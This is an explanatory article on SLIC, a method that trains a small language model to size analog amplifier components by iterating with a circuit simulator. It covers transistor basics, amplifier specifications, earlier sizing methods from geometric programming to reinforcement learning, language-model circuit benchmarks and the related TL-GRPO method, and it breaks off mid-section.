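# SLIC: MIT's method for training a small language model to design analog circuits

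## What sizing an analog circuit involves

SLIC (Small LM Iterating on Circuits) is a method for training a small language model to choose component sizes in analog amplifiers. The model proposes changes to a circuit, reads a simulator's results and tries again. Xu, Gao and colleagues at MIT, IBM Research and the chip maker Analog Devices introduced the method in *SLIC* on 10 November 2026.

### Transistors and amplifiers

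A digital circuit works with two voltage levels, and small errors do no harm as long as the two stay distinguishable. In an analog circuit, the exact voltage carries the information. A radio antenna, for example, delivers a continuously varying signal that often measures less than a thousandth of a volt, and a circuit has to amplify it accurately before digital hardware can use it. Zewe (2026) wrote in *AI-driven technique could help engineers design analog chips faster*, MIT's 23 November announcement of SLIC, that analog chips also manage power and communication in electronic devices. Software automates much of digital design, but analog design has been hard to automate. In *Practical Aspects of Script-Based Analog Design Using Precomputed Lookup Tables*, the circuit designer Murmann (2024) attributes the difficulty to intricate trade-offs and the large number of possible designs.

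The basic component of these circuits is a type of transistor called a MOSFET. Current flows between two of its terminals, the source and the drain, and the voltage on a third terminal, the gate, controls how much. Almost no current flows when the gate voltage is below a level called the threshold. The channel that carries the current has a length (the distance from source to drain) and a width. At the same voltages, a wider channel carries more current and a longer one carries less. The manufacturing process fixes nearly everything else about the transistor, and in most modern processes the circuit designer can choose only the width and length, according to Murmann's textbook chapter *Transfer Characteristic of the Common-Source Voltage Amplifier*.

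The simplest amplifier consists of one transistor and a load, such as a resistor, between its drain and the power supply. The input signal goes to the gate. When the input voltage rises, the transistor conducts more current, so the voltage across the load increases and the output voltage at the drain falls. With suitable component sizes, the output voltage changes much more than the input voltage.

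Practical amplifiers combine several such transistors with others that supply steady currents and voltages. A circuit's *topology* is its components and the connections between them. *Sizing* means choosing the transistors' widths and lengths and the bias currents for a fixed topology. Bias currents are the steady currents that flow even when there is no signal. Xu and colleagues use 41 amplifier topologies for training and testing, each with 4 to 40 adjustable values.

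### The four specifications

A specification is a required value for a measured property. SLIC's main tests use four of them: gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin.

Gain is the change in output voltage divided by the change in input voltage that caused it. Engineers usually state it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which the ratio equals 10^(dB/20). A gain of 40 dB is a ratio of 10^(40/20) = 100, so a one-millivolt change at the input produces a 100-millivolt change at the output. Zero decibels is a ratio of one, and a negative decibel value means the output signal is smaller than the input. If an amplifier has too little gain, a weak signal stays too weak for the next circuit to use.

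Power is the supply voltage times the current the circuit draws. An amplifier consumes power even without an input signal because its bias currents keep flowing. Excess power drains batteries and heats the chip.

Every amplifier loses gain at high frequencies. The −3 dB bandwidth is the frequency at which the gain has dropped to about 71 percent of its low-frequency value, a drop of 3 dB. An amplifier with too little bandwidth smooths out fast changes in the signal. In an example from Seoul National University's *Frequency Response* lecture slides, a video picture turns fuzzy because the voltage cannot jump quickly enough between full white and full black.

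Phase margin measures how far an amplifier with feedback is from oscillating. Designers often route part of an amplifier's output back to its input and subtract it there, which makes the circuit more predictable. But the amplifier delays fast signals, and at a high enough frequency the delay reaches half a cycle, or 180 degrees, which turns the subtraction into an addition. If a signal at that frequency still returns around the loop at full strength, the circuit oscillates by itself and is useless as an amplifier. The phase margin is how many degrees short of 180 the delay is at the frequency where the gain around the loop has fallen to one. If the margin is small, the output overshoots and rings after every sudden change in the input.

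For an amplifier with two stages, a common textbook approximation is

phase margin ≈ 90° − arctan(f_u / f_2)

where f_u is the frequency at which the loop gain reaches one and f_2 is the frequency around which a second source of delay sets in. If f_2 is ten times f_u, the margin is about 84 degrees. If the two are equal, it is 45. The two SLIC tasks that Xu and colleagues print in detail both accept anything from 30 to 90 degrees.

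### Why the specifications conflict

A calculation on a single transistor is enough to show the problem. Suppose that the load is an ideal source of constant current instead of a resistor. The gain, leaving aside its sign, is then the product of two quantities. The transconductance, g_m, is the change in current per volt of change at the gate. The output resistance, r_o, is high if the current hardly changes when the drain voltage moves. *Transfer Characteristic of the Common-Source Voltage Amplifier* gives these approximations:

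g_m = 2I / V_OV

r_o = 1 / (λI), with λ = 0.1 / L

gain = g_m × r_o = 2 / (λ × V_OV)

I is the current, L is the channel length in micrometers, and V_OV is the overdrive, which is the gate voltage minus the threshold voltage. With a length of 1 micrometer and an overdrive of 0.15 volts, the gain is 2 / (0.1 × 0.15), or about 133. Doubling the length halves λ, which doubles both the output resistance and the gain.

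The drawback of a higher output resistance, r_o, is lower bandwidth. The load that the amplifier drives has some capacitance, C, which must charge or discharge for the output voltage to change. A higher resistance slows this, and the bandwidth is 1 / (2π × r_o × C). The table assumes a capacitance of one picofarad and a 5-volt supply, both round numbers for illustration. Its widths are the ones that keep the overdrive at 0.15 volts.

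| | Starting design | Doubled length | Doubled length and current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel length | 1 µm | 2 µm | 2 µm |
| Channel width | 178 µm | 356 µm | 711 µm |
| Current | 100 µA | 100 µA | 200 µA |
| Output resistance | 100 kΩ | 200 kΩ | 100 kΩ |
| Gain | 133 (42.5 dB) | 267 (48.5 dB) | 267 (48.5 dB) |
| Bandwidth | 1.6 MHz | 0.8 MHz | 1.6 MHz |
| Power | 0.5 mW | 0.5 mW | 1.0 mW |

The longer transistor has twice the gain and half the bandwidth. NPTEL's *Operating Principles of MOS Transistors*, from an Indian series of online lectures, states the same trade-off as a general rule. The designer can restore the bandwidth by increasing the current, but this doubles the power. These figures understate the last design's drawbacks, because its gate has eight times the area of the original one, so the circuit that drives it has roughly eight times as much capacitance to charge. In an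 amplifier with several stages, the extra capacitance adds delay and reduces the phase margin. A designer who corrects one specification at a time therefore tends to worsen another.

### Saturation, triode and bias

These formulas hold only while the transistor is in *saturation*, the operating region where the drain voltage is higher than the overdrive. In saturation, the gate controls the current, which barely changes with the drain voltage. If the drain voltage falls below the overdrive, the transistor enters the *triode* region, where it behaves much like an ordinary resistor.

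The difference is large. In one example, the supply is 5 volts, the load is a 10-kilohm resistor, and the transistor has a threshold of 0.5 volts and a channel ten times as wide as it is long. With a steady 1.5 volts on the gate, the output rests at 2.5 volts, the transistor is in saturation, and the gain is 5, or 14 dB. With a steady 3 volts on the gate, the same equations give an output of 0.4 volts, deep in the triode region. The gain is about 0.17, or −15 dB, so the circuit shrinks the signal. With less than 0.5 volts on the gate, the transistor is off, the output stays at 5 volts, and no signal gets through.

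The transistor has the same size in all three cases and differs only in its *bias*, the steady voltages and currents around which the signal varies. On a chip, other transistors generate these voltages and currents. If one of them is badly sized, it can push another transistor out of saturation and stop the whole circuit from amplifying, even if it never carries the signal. Xu and colleagues print one starting design in which the input transistors are in triode and the gain is −123.2 dB, so less than a millionth of the signal reaches the output. SLIC's model receives information about such causes because the simulator reports the operating region of individual transistors along with the measured performance.

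### The designer's loop

A designer usually calculates a first set of sizes by hand, as above, and then tests them in a SPICE-family simulator, which solves far more detailed equations for each transistor to compute how the circuit would behave. The designer compares the results with the specifications, revises the sizes and simulates again.

The error in a hand calculation depends on the equations used. Murmann compared two formulas with a simulation of a two-stage amplifier. The simplest textbook formula predicted a phase margin of 83.6 degrees, a more complete one predicted 77.0, and the simulator gave 76.4. The designer cannot know the size of the error before running the simulation.

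Sizing is difficult because a simulator computes performance from sizes, while the designer starts with the required performance and needs the sizes. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a circuit with 20 adjustable values and only ten settings for each has 10²⁰ possible designs. Murmann calls near-random adjustment by hand "by far the worst option", because the designer has to start over for every new manufacturing process and nobody can reconstruct how the designer arrived at the result. He wants designers to understand a circuit well enough to calculate a design and then confirm it with the simulator. His complaint could also apply to an automatic loop of changes and simulations, though SLIC's model at least writes out reasons for each set of changes.

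Sizing comes after choosing a topology and before layout, the drawing of the physical shapes that the manufacturer will produce on the chip. *LLM Agent Assisted Workflow for Analog Circuit Design Data Collection* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation by SLIC's lead author, divided circuit design into selecting or discovering a topology and then sizing it. In practice the stages are not fully separate, because wires in the layout add resistance and capacitance that can make a design miss targets it met before layout. In *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026), six AI agents carried designs from specifications to layout. Only 35.2 percent of the final analog submissions qualified, partly because agents did not account for how the stages affect one another. SLIC attempts only sizing, taking the topology as given and stopping before layout.

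### Manufacturing processes and their models

A simulation can only be as accurate as its description of the transistors, which depends on the chip's factory and manufacturing process. A *technology node* is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length such as 65 nanometers (nm). Bruun notes in *CMOS Analog IC Design* that smaller nodes mostly benefit digital circuits. The calculation above suggests that this is because analog designers often need long transistors to get enough gain.

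For each of its processes, a manufacturer supplies a *process design kit* (PDK), which contains the device models that the simulator needs and the rules that a design must obey. PDKs are confidential, so researchers who want to publish their data need a substitute. The *Predictive Technology Model* (PTM) is a public set of transistor models that approximate a given node without describing any manufacturer's process. SLIC's main training uses the 65 nm PTM. Xu and colleagues then test SLIC with the PTM for nodes from 22 to 130 nm and with a commercial 65 nm PDK from the manufacturer TSMC. Two 65 nm processes can still differ in what they allow, and sizes that satisfy all four specifications in one may fail in the other.

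### Language models and how they learn

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragments are likely to come next and picking one. Its output depends on its *parameters*, numbers that training adjusts, which are separate from the circuit's adjustable values. SLIC's model has about 4 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a competing model, has 763 billion. A model with fewer parameters needs less memory and computation, and according to Zewe, SLIC's model can run on a laptop.

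Parameters are also called weights. Anyone can download a model with *open weights*, run it on their own machines and train it further. SLIC starts from such a model, Qwen3.5-4B. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, another model SLIC is compared with in the tests, is closed, so users send their text to a hosted service and never receive the weights.

Training a language model from scratch takes an enormous amount of text. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the parameters of an already trained model using a much smaller amount of specialized material. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. SLIC uses both. Its RL method, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to others in its group.

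Reinforcement learning depends on a score that the model can't raise just by sounding convincing. Such a score is hard to get for an essay, but for an amplifier, the simulator measures the gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin of each working design, and a short calculation compares them with the targets.

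## Automatic sizing before language models

*Optimal Design of a CMOS Op-Amp via Geometric Programming* (Hershenson, Boyd and Lee, 2001) reviewed more than 20 years of programs for automatic sizing. Some encoded an expert's design rules. Others started from one design and kept making small improvements, but often stopped at a design that no small change could improve, even though a very different one was better. Simulated annealing lowers this risk by occasionally accepting a change that makes the design worse, but it can be very slow. Genetic algorithms simulate many designs, alter the best ones to produce the next set, and repeat.

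### Sizing from equations

Hershenson and colleagues sized amplifiers by geometric programming, which works on formulas and needs no simulator during the search. The designer has to express the circuit's performance through *posynomials*, which are sums of terms, each a positive coefficient multiplied by powers of the variables. The powers can be negative or fractional.

The single-transistor amplifier with the 5-volt supply, described above, fits this form. Its equations reduce to

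gain = 100 × W^0.5 × L^0.5 × I^−0.5

bandwidth = 0.016 × I × L^−1

power = 0.005 × I

with the width W and length L in micrometers, the current I in microamperes, the bandwidth in megahertz and the power in milliwatts. A geometric program minimizes one posynomial, such as the power, while keeping others at or below 1. A required gain of at least 267 becomes 2.67 × W^−0.5 × L^−0.5 × I^0.5 ≤ 1.

This form lets a solver find the best design overall by working with the logarithms of the variables. The logarithm of each single term is a plain sum, and the logarithm of a posynomial is a convex function, shaped like a bowl, so a solver that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point wherever it starts. Suppose the designer wants the lowest power with a gain of at least 267, a bandwidth of at least 1.6 MHz and an overdrive of at least 0.15 volts. The gain and overdrive limits require a length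 of at least 2 micrometers, and the bandwidth limit then requires a current of at least 200 microamperes. The solver would return the last design in the earlier table, which has the lowest power possible under these formulas.

Hershenson and colleagues applied the method to a common two-stage amplifier with 18 variables: the widths and lengths of eight transistors, a bias current and a capacitor. They maximized the frequency at which the gain falls to one, with limits on power, area, noise, phase margin and several other properties. The solver took less than a second and reached 86 MHz. If no design can meet a set of specifications, the solver proves it. It also calculates how much loosening each limit would improve the result. In this example, loosening the phase margin requirement by 10 percent would have raised the frequency by about 17.6 percent, while allowing 10 percent more noise would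 have raised it by only 2.4 percent.

This speed made it practical to plan for manufacturing variation. The researchers applied the same limits to 27 combinations of supply voltage, bias current and a property of the transistors' insulating layer. The resulting amplifier reached 72 MHz and met every specification in all 27 cases. The original design reached 77 MHz even in its worst case, but its power consumption could rise by 15 percent and its gain could fall by 20 percent.

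Someone first had to derive the formulas for each topology, which took expertise in both circuits and optimization. Some properties did not fit the form, such as the amplifier's rejection of disturbances on the positive supply, so designers had to check them afterward. Phase margin fit only after the researchers replaced arctan(x) with x. In the two-stage formula given earlier, this makes almost no difference when f_2 is ten times f_u, but when the two are equal it gives a margin of 33 degrees instead of 45, which errs on the safe side by underestimating the margin.

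The formulas also had to match real transistors. Hershenson and colleagues got close agreement with a detailed simulator after replacing a textbook expression for output conductance (the inverse of output resistance) with one fitted to data. Their example used a 0.8-micrometer process, with transistors far longer than the shortest available today. Later researchers fitted posynomials to simulation results automatically, which saved much of the manual work, but posynomials capture the behavior of small modern transistors poorly.

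### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization needs no equations for the circuit. It treats the simulator as a black box that takes sizes and returns performance, and it puts a lot of computation into choosing each simulation well. Oh, Won and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe a version for circuits that works as follows:

1. Simulate a small set of designs spread across the allowed sizes.
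2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results for each specification. For any untried design, the model gives a predicted value and an uncertainty, which is generally larger far from the designs already simulated.
3. Use the model to score a large number of untried designs, which is much cheaper than simulating them.
4. Simulate the design with the highest score, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

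The score has to balance designs with good predicted performance against designs whose predictions are very uncertain. It includes the probability that a design meets a specification. If the required gain is 40 dB and the model predicts 38 dB with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.5 dB, the probability is about 0.003 percent. A design with the same prediction but an uncertainty of 4 dB has a 31 percent chance, so it is much more worth simulating. The method multiplies the probabilities for all the specifications, so four specifications with an 80 percent chance each give a joint chance of 41 percent. Once the search has found an acceptable design, the score also includes the expected improvement over it.

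According to Oh and colleagues, standard Bayesian optimization often finds a successful design within 100 to 300 simulations. But it scales poorly to long searches because the time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of simulations.

Circuits with many adjustable values cause another problem, because nearly every possible design is far from any simulated one. The uncertainty is therefore high almost everywhere, and the search keeps exploring instead of refining its best results. In *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019) also criticized the usual assumption that the measured quantity varies in a similar way across the whole search space. Amplifiers violate this assumption, since their gain can collapse when one transistor leaves saturation.

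TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimization) fits a model only within a box around the best design found so far. The sides of the box double after several consecutive improvements and halve after several consecutive failures. When the box shrinks below a minimum size, TuRBO discards it and starts a new one. It can also run several boxes at once. To choose the next design, it draws a random function from each box's model, one that is plausible given the data, and picks the point with the best value across all the boxes. Promising boxes therefore receive more of the simulations.

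On a robot-pushing problem with 14 variables, TuRBO reached an average reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, while an earlier method had a median of 8.3 after 30,000. Eriksson and colleagues did not test TuRBO on circuits, but Xu and colleagues chose it as the numerical optimizer to compare with SLIC.

Bayesian optimization for circuits is still improving. Oh and colleagues point out that acceptable designs can form several separate regions, and an ordinary search may spend its whole budget in a region where the model is wrong. Their method, ATLAS, groups the designs the model considers promising into regions. It multiplies each design's usual score by 1/√(1 + v), where v is the number of times the search has already picked a design from that region, so the score is halved after three picks. ATLAS also gives a bonus to designs between regions or far from all of them. On four circuits, it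 needed fewer simulations to find acceptable designs than the Bayesian and reinforcement learning methods in the comparison.

### AutoCkt

A genetic algorithm or a Bayesian search normally starts over when the target changes. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by training a *policy*, a neural network that chooses what to do next, on many targets and reusing it for new ones. Settaluri, Haj-Ali and colleagues (2020) at Berkeley did this in *AutoCkt*.

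AutoCkt's network receives the circuit's current sizes, its simulated performance and the target. Each size lies on a grid of allowed values, and the network can move it up or down one step or leave it unchanged. The simulator then evaluates the new design. Each attempt starts with every size at the middle of its grid and, on the two-stage amplifier below, lasts at most 30 simulations.

For each specification that the design must reach, the reward contains the term

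(measured − required) / (measured + required)

with any positive value replaced by zero. A gain of 200 when the target is 300 therefore contributes −0.2, and exceeding the target earns nothing extra. A smaller term rewards reductions in quantities such as power, and a design that meets the target earns a bonus of 10.

Settaluri and colleagues trained the network on 50 random targets for a two-stage amplifier, using the 45 nm PTM. It then met 963 of 1,000 new targets within the same range, with an average of 27 simulations for each success. A genetic algorithm needed 1,063 simulations. The 37 failures clustered at very low bias currents, and the researchers suspect that those targets were impossible to meet.

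The 27 simulations don't include training, which took on the order of 10,000. Each target takes about 1,000 fewer simulations than with the genetic algorithm, so the savings offset training after roughly ten targets on the same circuit. Training took only 1.3 hours on eight processor cores because each simulation took 25 milliseconds.

The genetic algorithm was a fairly weak baseline. A harder test included the effects of layout, and each simulation took 91 seconds. In this test, the researchers compared AutoCkt with a genetic algorithm that used a neural network to reject poor candidates. That method needed 220 simulations, while AutoCkt needed 23. AutoCkt met all 40 targets without retraining, although it had trained only on simulations without layout.

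### GCN-RL Circuit Designer

AutoCkt's network has inputs and outputs for one particular circuit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), at MIT and the University of Texas at Austin, wanted a policy that could transfer what it learned to another circuit or technology node. In *GCN-RL Circuit Designer*, they represented the circuit as a graph, with components as points and wires as lines. The network receives each component's type and, for transistors, properties such as the threshold voltage. Each layer then combines each component's information with that of its neighbors, and seven layers are enough for information to travel across the entire circuit.

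The network chooses actual sizes instead of steps up or down. It sets each transistor's width, length and multiplier, as well as the values of resistors and capacitors. The reward is a single figure of merit, a weighted sum of the measured properties after scaling them to comparable ranges. If a circuit has required specifications, missing any of them makes the reward negative. A second network learns to predict the reward, and the first uses those predictions to adjust its choices.

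Wang and colleagues ran the method for 10,000 simulations on each of four circuits and gave Bayesian optimization the same running time, about five hours. The table shows the average figures of merit over three runs, next to those of human designs. A transimpedance amplifier turns a current into a voltage, and a low-dropout regulator keeps a supply voltage steady.

| Circuit | Human design | Bayesian optimization | GCN-RL |
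|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage transimpedance amplifier | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.69 |
| Two-stage voltage amplifier | 2.02 | 1.85 | 2.23 |
| Three-stage transimpedance amplifier | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Low-dropout regulator | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

A higher figure of merit does not always mean a more useful circuit. In the first row, GCN-RL's best design had about 22 times the gain of the human design but a bandwidth of 1.03 GHz instead of 5.95 GHz, so an engineer who needed the higher bandwidth would keep the human design.

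The evidence for transfer is stronger between technology nodes than between topologies. The researchers trained the policy at 180 nm, then allowed it only 300 simulations at 45 nm. On the three-stage amplifier it scored 1.06, against 0.53 for a policy trained from scratch. Transfer from the two-stage to the three-stage transimpedance amplifier helped less. The transferred policy scored 0.78, against 0.63 from scratch, with considerable variation between runs, and remained far below the 1.40 reached with a full 10,000 simulations. Without the graph layers, this transfer brought no benefit.

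### Recent advances and remaining limits

Reinforcement learning for sizing has kept advancing without language models. Gürsoy, Uhlich and colleagues (2026), a team led from Sony, noticed that policies waste many training simulations in regions with no good designs. *Lighthouse RL* saves designs that come close to the requirements and starts later training attempts from them. On two amplifiers with 11 and 29 adjustable values, they report a 100 percent success rate, compared with 0 to 87 percent for other methods. For targets beyond the training range, the rate was 75 percent, compared with 0 to 50 percent.

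Others have reduced the time each training step takes. In the 2026 conference paper *Balancing Speed and Accuracy for Robust Analog-Mixed Signal Circuit Design*, Guo, Fu and colleagues trained a policy mostly on a neural network's predictions of SPICE results. Their circuit has 38 adjustable values and prepares signals for conversion to digital form. With no SPICE runs during the policy's training, 77.6 percent of its designs met the easier of two accuracy targets. Using SPICE for 1 percent of the steps raised this to 90.9 percent, but increased the time for a thousand steps from 3 minutes to 28.

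These methods still require substantial work for a new topology. Geometric programming needs new formulas, Bayesian optimization needs a new search, and policies usually need more training. *GCN-RL Circuit Designer* shows that a policy can transfer some of what it has learned, but only between two closely related amplifiers.

Most of these methods also don't explain their choices. Geometric programming is a partial exception, because its solver reports which specifications limit a design. A policy such as AutoCkt outputs only changes to sizes, and an engineer cannot tell from its weights why it widened a particular transistor. *AnaFlow* (2025), which proposes using language models for sizing, calls this a major barrier to adoption in industry, since designers hesitate to trust results they can't interpret. Xu and colleagues likewise cite transfer between circuits and readable reasoning as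 reasons for using a language model in SLIC.

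## Language models turn to circuit design, 2024 to 2026

Language models train on text that includes circuit textbooks and papers, so a model may have useful knowledge about an amplifier before the first simulation. The MIT thesis *Empowering Analog Integrated Circuit Design through Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Terpstra, 2024) proposed using this knowledge to guide numerical optimizers, but the first experiments improved neither the designs nor the speed of the search. Over the next two years, some researchers found better ways to prompt existing models, and others trained models specifically for circuits.

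### What GPT-4o knew about circuits

Ruonan Han's group at MIT, which later developed SLIC, began by testing what existing models understood about circuits. *CIRCUIT* (Skelic, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 510 questions, made by giving each of 102 templates five sets of numbers. One of the simplest asks for the current through a 100-ohm resistor with 5 volts across it. Most templates include a diagram, and 79 also have a *netlist*, a text list of each component and the points it connects to.

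GPT-4o, the best of the three 2024 models in the test, answered 48 percent of the questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 27 percent of the templates. The second figure is the better measure of understanding, because a model that understands a circuit should be able to analyze it with any component values.

The researchers also checked many of GPT-4o's answers by hand. On the questions with netlists, 58.5 percent of the answers contained a reasoning error and only 7.1 percent a mathematical one. In 36.2 percent, the model got the connections between components wrong. *CircuChain* (2026) objects that benchmarks with diagrams do not separate errors in reading an image from errors in reasoning. The objection is fair, but misread diagrams probably explain only part of the result, since adding the netlists raised GPT-4o's score on these questions only from 40.8 to 42.5 percent.

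### Circuits written as Python code

In *AnalogCoder*, Lai, Lee and colleagues used language models to design whole circuits. The user describes a circuit in words, such as a one-transistor amplifier with a resistor as its load. The model then writes a Python program that lists the components and connections, and a software library converts the program into input for a SPICE simulator. The researchers chose Python because the models' training data contains far more of it than SPICE code. Switching from SPICE to Python raised GPT-3.5's average success rate from 13.9 to 21.4 percent.

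AnalogCoder checks each circuit in four stages:

1. The circuit has the required inputs, outputs and components.
2. The simulation runs, and every transistor is switched on and in saturation.
3. The output responds when the input voltage changes.
4. The circuit does its job, so an oscillator must oscillate, for example.

If a check fails, the model receives an error message and tries again, with a limit of three versions. Working circuits go into a library, and the model can take parts from it for larger designs.

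The test had 24 tasks. With the library, GPT-4o solved 20 of them at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 15 tasks without it. The open-weight model Llama 3 solved 11 with the library. The five circuits that GPT-4o solved only with the library were an oscillator and four that perform mathematical operations such as addition, all of which can use a finished amplifier as a component. No model solved the remaining four tasks, which included a phase-locked loop, a circuit that synchronizes one oscillating signal with another.

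These results concern topology much more than sizing. A circuit passes if it works, even if it performs poorly, and Lai and colleagues left improving its performance to existing sizing methods.

### Language models that direct an optimizer

*LEDRO* (Kochar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model for sizing, but to choose ranges instead of exact sizes. Its optimizer was TuRBO, the Bayesian method described above. One of the researchers, Xin Zhang of IBM, later worked on SLIC.

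LEDRO starts with 200 simulations across the full range of allowed sizes. It discards designs with a gain below 0 dB and gives the five best of the rest to Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, along with the netlist and each transistor's operating region. The model outputs a narrower range for each adjustable value, and TuRBO runs 100 simulations within those ranges. The model then receives the results, reviews its earlier choices and proposes new ranges. After ten rounds, LEDRO has used 1,200 simulations.

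The researchers tested LEDRO on 22 amplifier topologies at four technology nodes from 7 to 16 nm. Their figure of merit adds terms like those in AutoCkt's reward, with gain counting three times as much as the other properties. It is zero if a design meets every target and negative otherwise. On the 12 more complex amplifiers at 7 nm, LEDRO averaged −0.53, while TuRBO alone averaged −1.19 after 2,000 simulations. If the entire shortfall were in the gain, these scores would correspond to about 49 dB and 30 dB, against a target of 70 dB. LEDRO needed 417 simulations on average to match TuRBO's best result, which took TuRBO 992. On the simpler amplifiers, the improvement was small, from −1.57 to −1.45.

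LEDRO was a better search method than TuRBO alone, but its designs still missed targets on average. The researchers didn't compare the model with a simple rule for narrowing the ranges, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's knowledge of circuits.

*AutoSizer* (Yu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory at the machine learning conference ICML, gives the language model more control. It has two nested loops. In the inner one, the model chooses an optimization algorithm, such as a genetic algorithm or Bayesian optimization, which then searches for sizes within a limited set of options. If the search finds no acceptable design or stops improving, the outer loop changes the options. LEDRO starts with the full range and narrows it, while AutoSizer starts with a few important values and adds others only when necessary.

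In one example, an amplifier has four adjustable widths with nine settings each, or 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations. The model classed one width as less important than the others and fixed it. It then chose five settings for the width of the input transistors and four for each of the other two widths, which left 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 combinations. The first search therefore takes very little computation, but the 80 combinations may not include an acceptable design.

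Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark of 24 circuits, including amplifiers, oscillators, filters and voltage regulators. It uses SKY130, a process design kit that its manufacturer has made public. They report that AutoSizer succeeded more often, found better designs and converged faster than both conventional optimizers and earlier systems based on language models.

Both systems leave the exact sizes to an optimizer, because Yu and colleagues consider language models unsuited to precise numerical work. In *EEsizer*, Liu and Chitnis (2025) had the language model choose the sizes and revise them after each simulation. They tried eight models on six basic circuits, then used the three strongest on a 20-transistor amplifier at process nodes from 180 to 90 nm. Like *EEsizer*, SLIC works without a separate optimizer.

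### What newer models can do

The models in the 2024 tests are long out of date. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, published in September 2026, gave newer models 50 tasks written by 17 chip designers. The model receives only the specifications and has two hours to choose a topology, size its components and run its own simulations. A separate program then tests the final circuit, which passes only if it meets every requirement under all the specified operating conditions.

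Claude Fable 5 passed 78 percent of its attempts, Claude Opus 5 passed 69 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 68 percent. The weakest of the 15 configurations passed 8 percent. All four configurations that passed more than 50 percent used closed models. An attempt with Claude Fable 5 cost about $32, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, passed 42 percent at $0.37 per attempt.

Nearly all the failed circuits followed the format's rules but missed electrical requirements. One experiment helps separate the difficulty of sizing from that of choosing a topology. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a suitable topology for each task, with all the sizes removed, and allowed six hours. Its pass rate rose from 59.3 to 78.0 percent. The other 22 percent of attempts failed even with a workable topology, so sizing was still a substantial obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.7 percentage points from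 the same help, although it reached working designs sooner.

Recent sizing systems also target larger circuits and stricter requirements. *AgenticSizing* (2026) uses a team of language-model agents to divide a circuit into functional blocks before sizing it. The largest of its eight test circuits has 55 transistors and 60 adjustable values, while SLIC's circuits have at most 40 adjustable values. *AaLLM* (2026) generates a topology, then divides sizing among three agents: one diagnoses the latest simulation, another chooses a strategy and the third changes the values.

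*AnalogScout* (Long, 2026) addresses variation in manufacturing, supply voltage and temperature. A design has to work under all the expected combinations, and simulating every candidate under each of them is slow. AnalogScout needs fewer simulations because it reuses verified designs and calculates sizes for parts of the circuit from equations. On three amplifiers, its designs used 43.3 percent less power than those of CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, after 16,000 simulations each. It matched the final result of CMA-ES after about 1,100 simulations, or 7 percent as many.

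### Training models on circuit data

A system built on prompts is limited by the ability of the model it uses. Training can improve the model, but it requires suitable data, and companies keep most analog designs secret.

AnalogSeeker's training material came from textbooks, which can teach a model why a longer channel raises the gain. But most of the work in sizing is changing a transistor's width, reading the simulation results and changing the width again, and textbooks are less likely to show that process.

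A simulator can help produce other kinds of data. In *AnalogCoder-Pro*, Lai, Poddar and colleagues (2025) generated circuits from 153 written descriptions of amplifiers and kept only those that worked in simulation. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting 390 netlists raised its average success rate at generating circuits from 8.8 to 17.7 percent. The model also improved on some other types of circuit. Its success rate for current mirrors, which copy a current from one part of a circuit to another, rose from 1.7 to 45 percent. But it still failed at nearly every attempt to design an oscillator or an operational amplifier, a high-gain amplifier with two inputs.

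AUTOCIRCUIT-RL, whose authors include IBM researchers, used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate topologies, so the model could learn from circuits it had proposed as well as from examples. It still decided only which components to connect, not their sizes.

### TL-GRPO

The closest relative of SLIC is TL-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for sizing that Li, Li and colleagues introduced in January 2026. Xu and colleagues regard it as concurrent work. Li and colleagues, at Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The model has up to five turns per task. In each turn, it writes an analysis and proposes a value for every adjustable size, and the simulator returns the measured performance.

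Each proposal sets every value, so its result doesn't depend on the previous design. Earlier turns only provide information. The whole attempt gets the score of its best turn, so an unsuccessful experiment uses up a turn but doesn't lower the score.

Ordinary GRPO works poorly with this kind of scoring because it compares complete attempts and gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. Suppose the five designs in one attempt score 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the attempt as a whole scores 0.6. If the other attempts average less than 0.6, training makes all five proposals more likely, including the third, which scored much lower than the second.

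TL-GRPO (the letters TL stand for "turn-level") compares individual proposals instead:

1. The model makes one complete attempt.
2. The training program cuts the attempt at the start of each turn. This produces up to five histories, each containing the task and everything that happened before that turn.
3. The model generates eight alternative proposals from each history, and the simulator tests them all.
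4. The program calculates each proposal's advantage, A = (R − mean) / standard deviation, where R is the proposal's score and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group of eight.
5. Training makes proposals with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If four proposals score 0.3 and the other four score 0.5, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. All eight started from the same information, so a lucky earlier turn can't raise any proposal's advantage. Li and colleagues calculate that this takes no more compute than ordinary GRPO, since both methods generate 8 × 5 = 40 turns per task.

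The drawback is that TL-GRPO rewards each turn for its own result, although only the best turn counts in the end. If one kind of proposal always scores 0.5 and another scores 0.9 half the time and 0 otherwise, training would tend to favor the first because its average is higher. But over five independent turns, the second would have a 97 percent chance of reaching 0.9 at least once. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their scoring may undervalue exploratory changes that lead to better designs later.

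#### One amplifier over five turns

To score a design, TL-GRPO gives each specification a value p between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean:

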